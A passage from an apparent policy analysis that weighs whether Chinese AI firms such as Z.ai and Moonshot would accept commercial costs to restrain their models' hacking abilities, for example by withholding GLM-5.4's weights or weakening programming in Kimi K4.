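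### A choice that would cost customers

None of the four companies is known to have given up much yet. Z.ai sold subscriptions throughout its delay, Moonshot still had the most capable open-weight hacking model, and Alibaba's decision probably made it money. Tencent may have given up more, but there is no public measure of how much.

GLM-5.4 is an early test of restraint, because Z.ai has promised to publish the model's weights after hardening it. If Z.ai found that the safeguards were still easy to remove, said so, and kept the weights private while Moonshot drew away Z.ai's users with an open model, that would be good evidence. The evidence would be stronger if Z.ai also limited the model's full hacking ability to vetted customers, which would probably reduce its subscriptions.

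Moonshot faces a harder choice. Its own results suggest that a large cut in hacking ability may require making its models worse at programming, which many of its customers pay for. It could accept a lower programming score in Kimi K4, or turn away foreign customers who want help with attacks and can't show a defensive purpose. The October draft wouldn't require either step, because it doesn't cover online services. If Moonshot took one of these steps while a rival did not, neither profit nor compliance would explain its decision.
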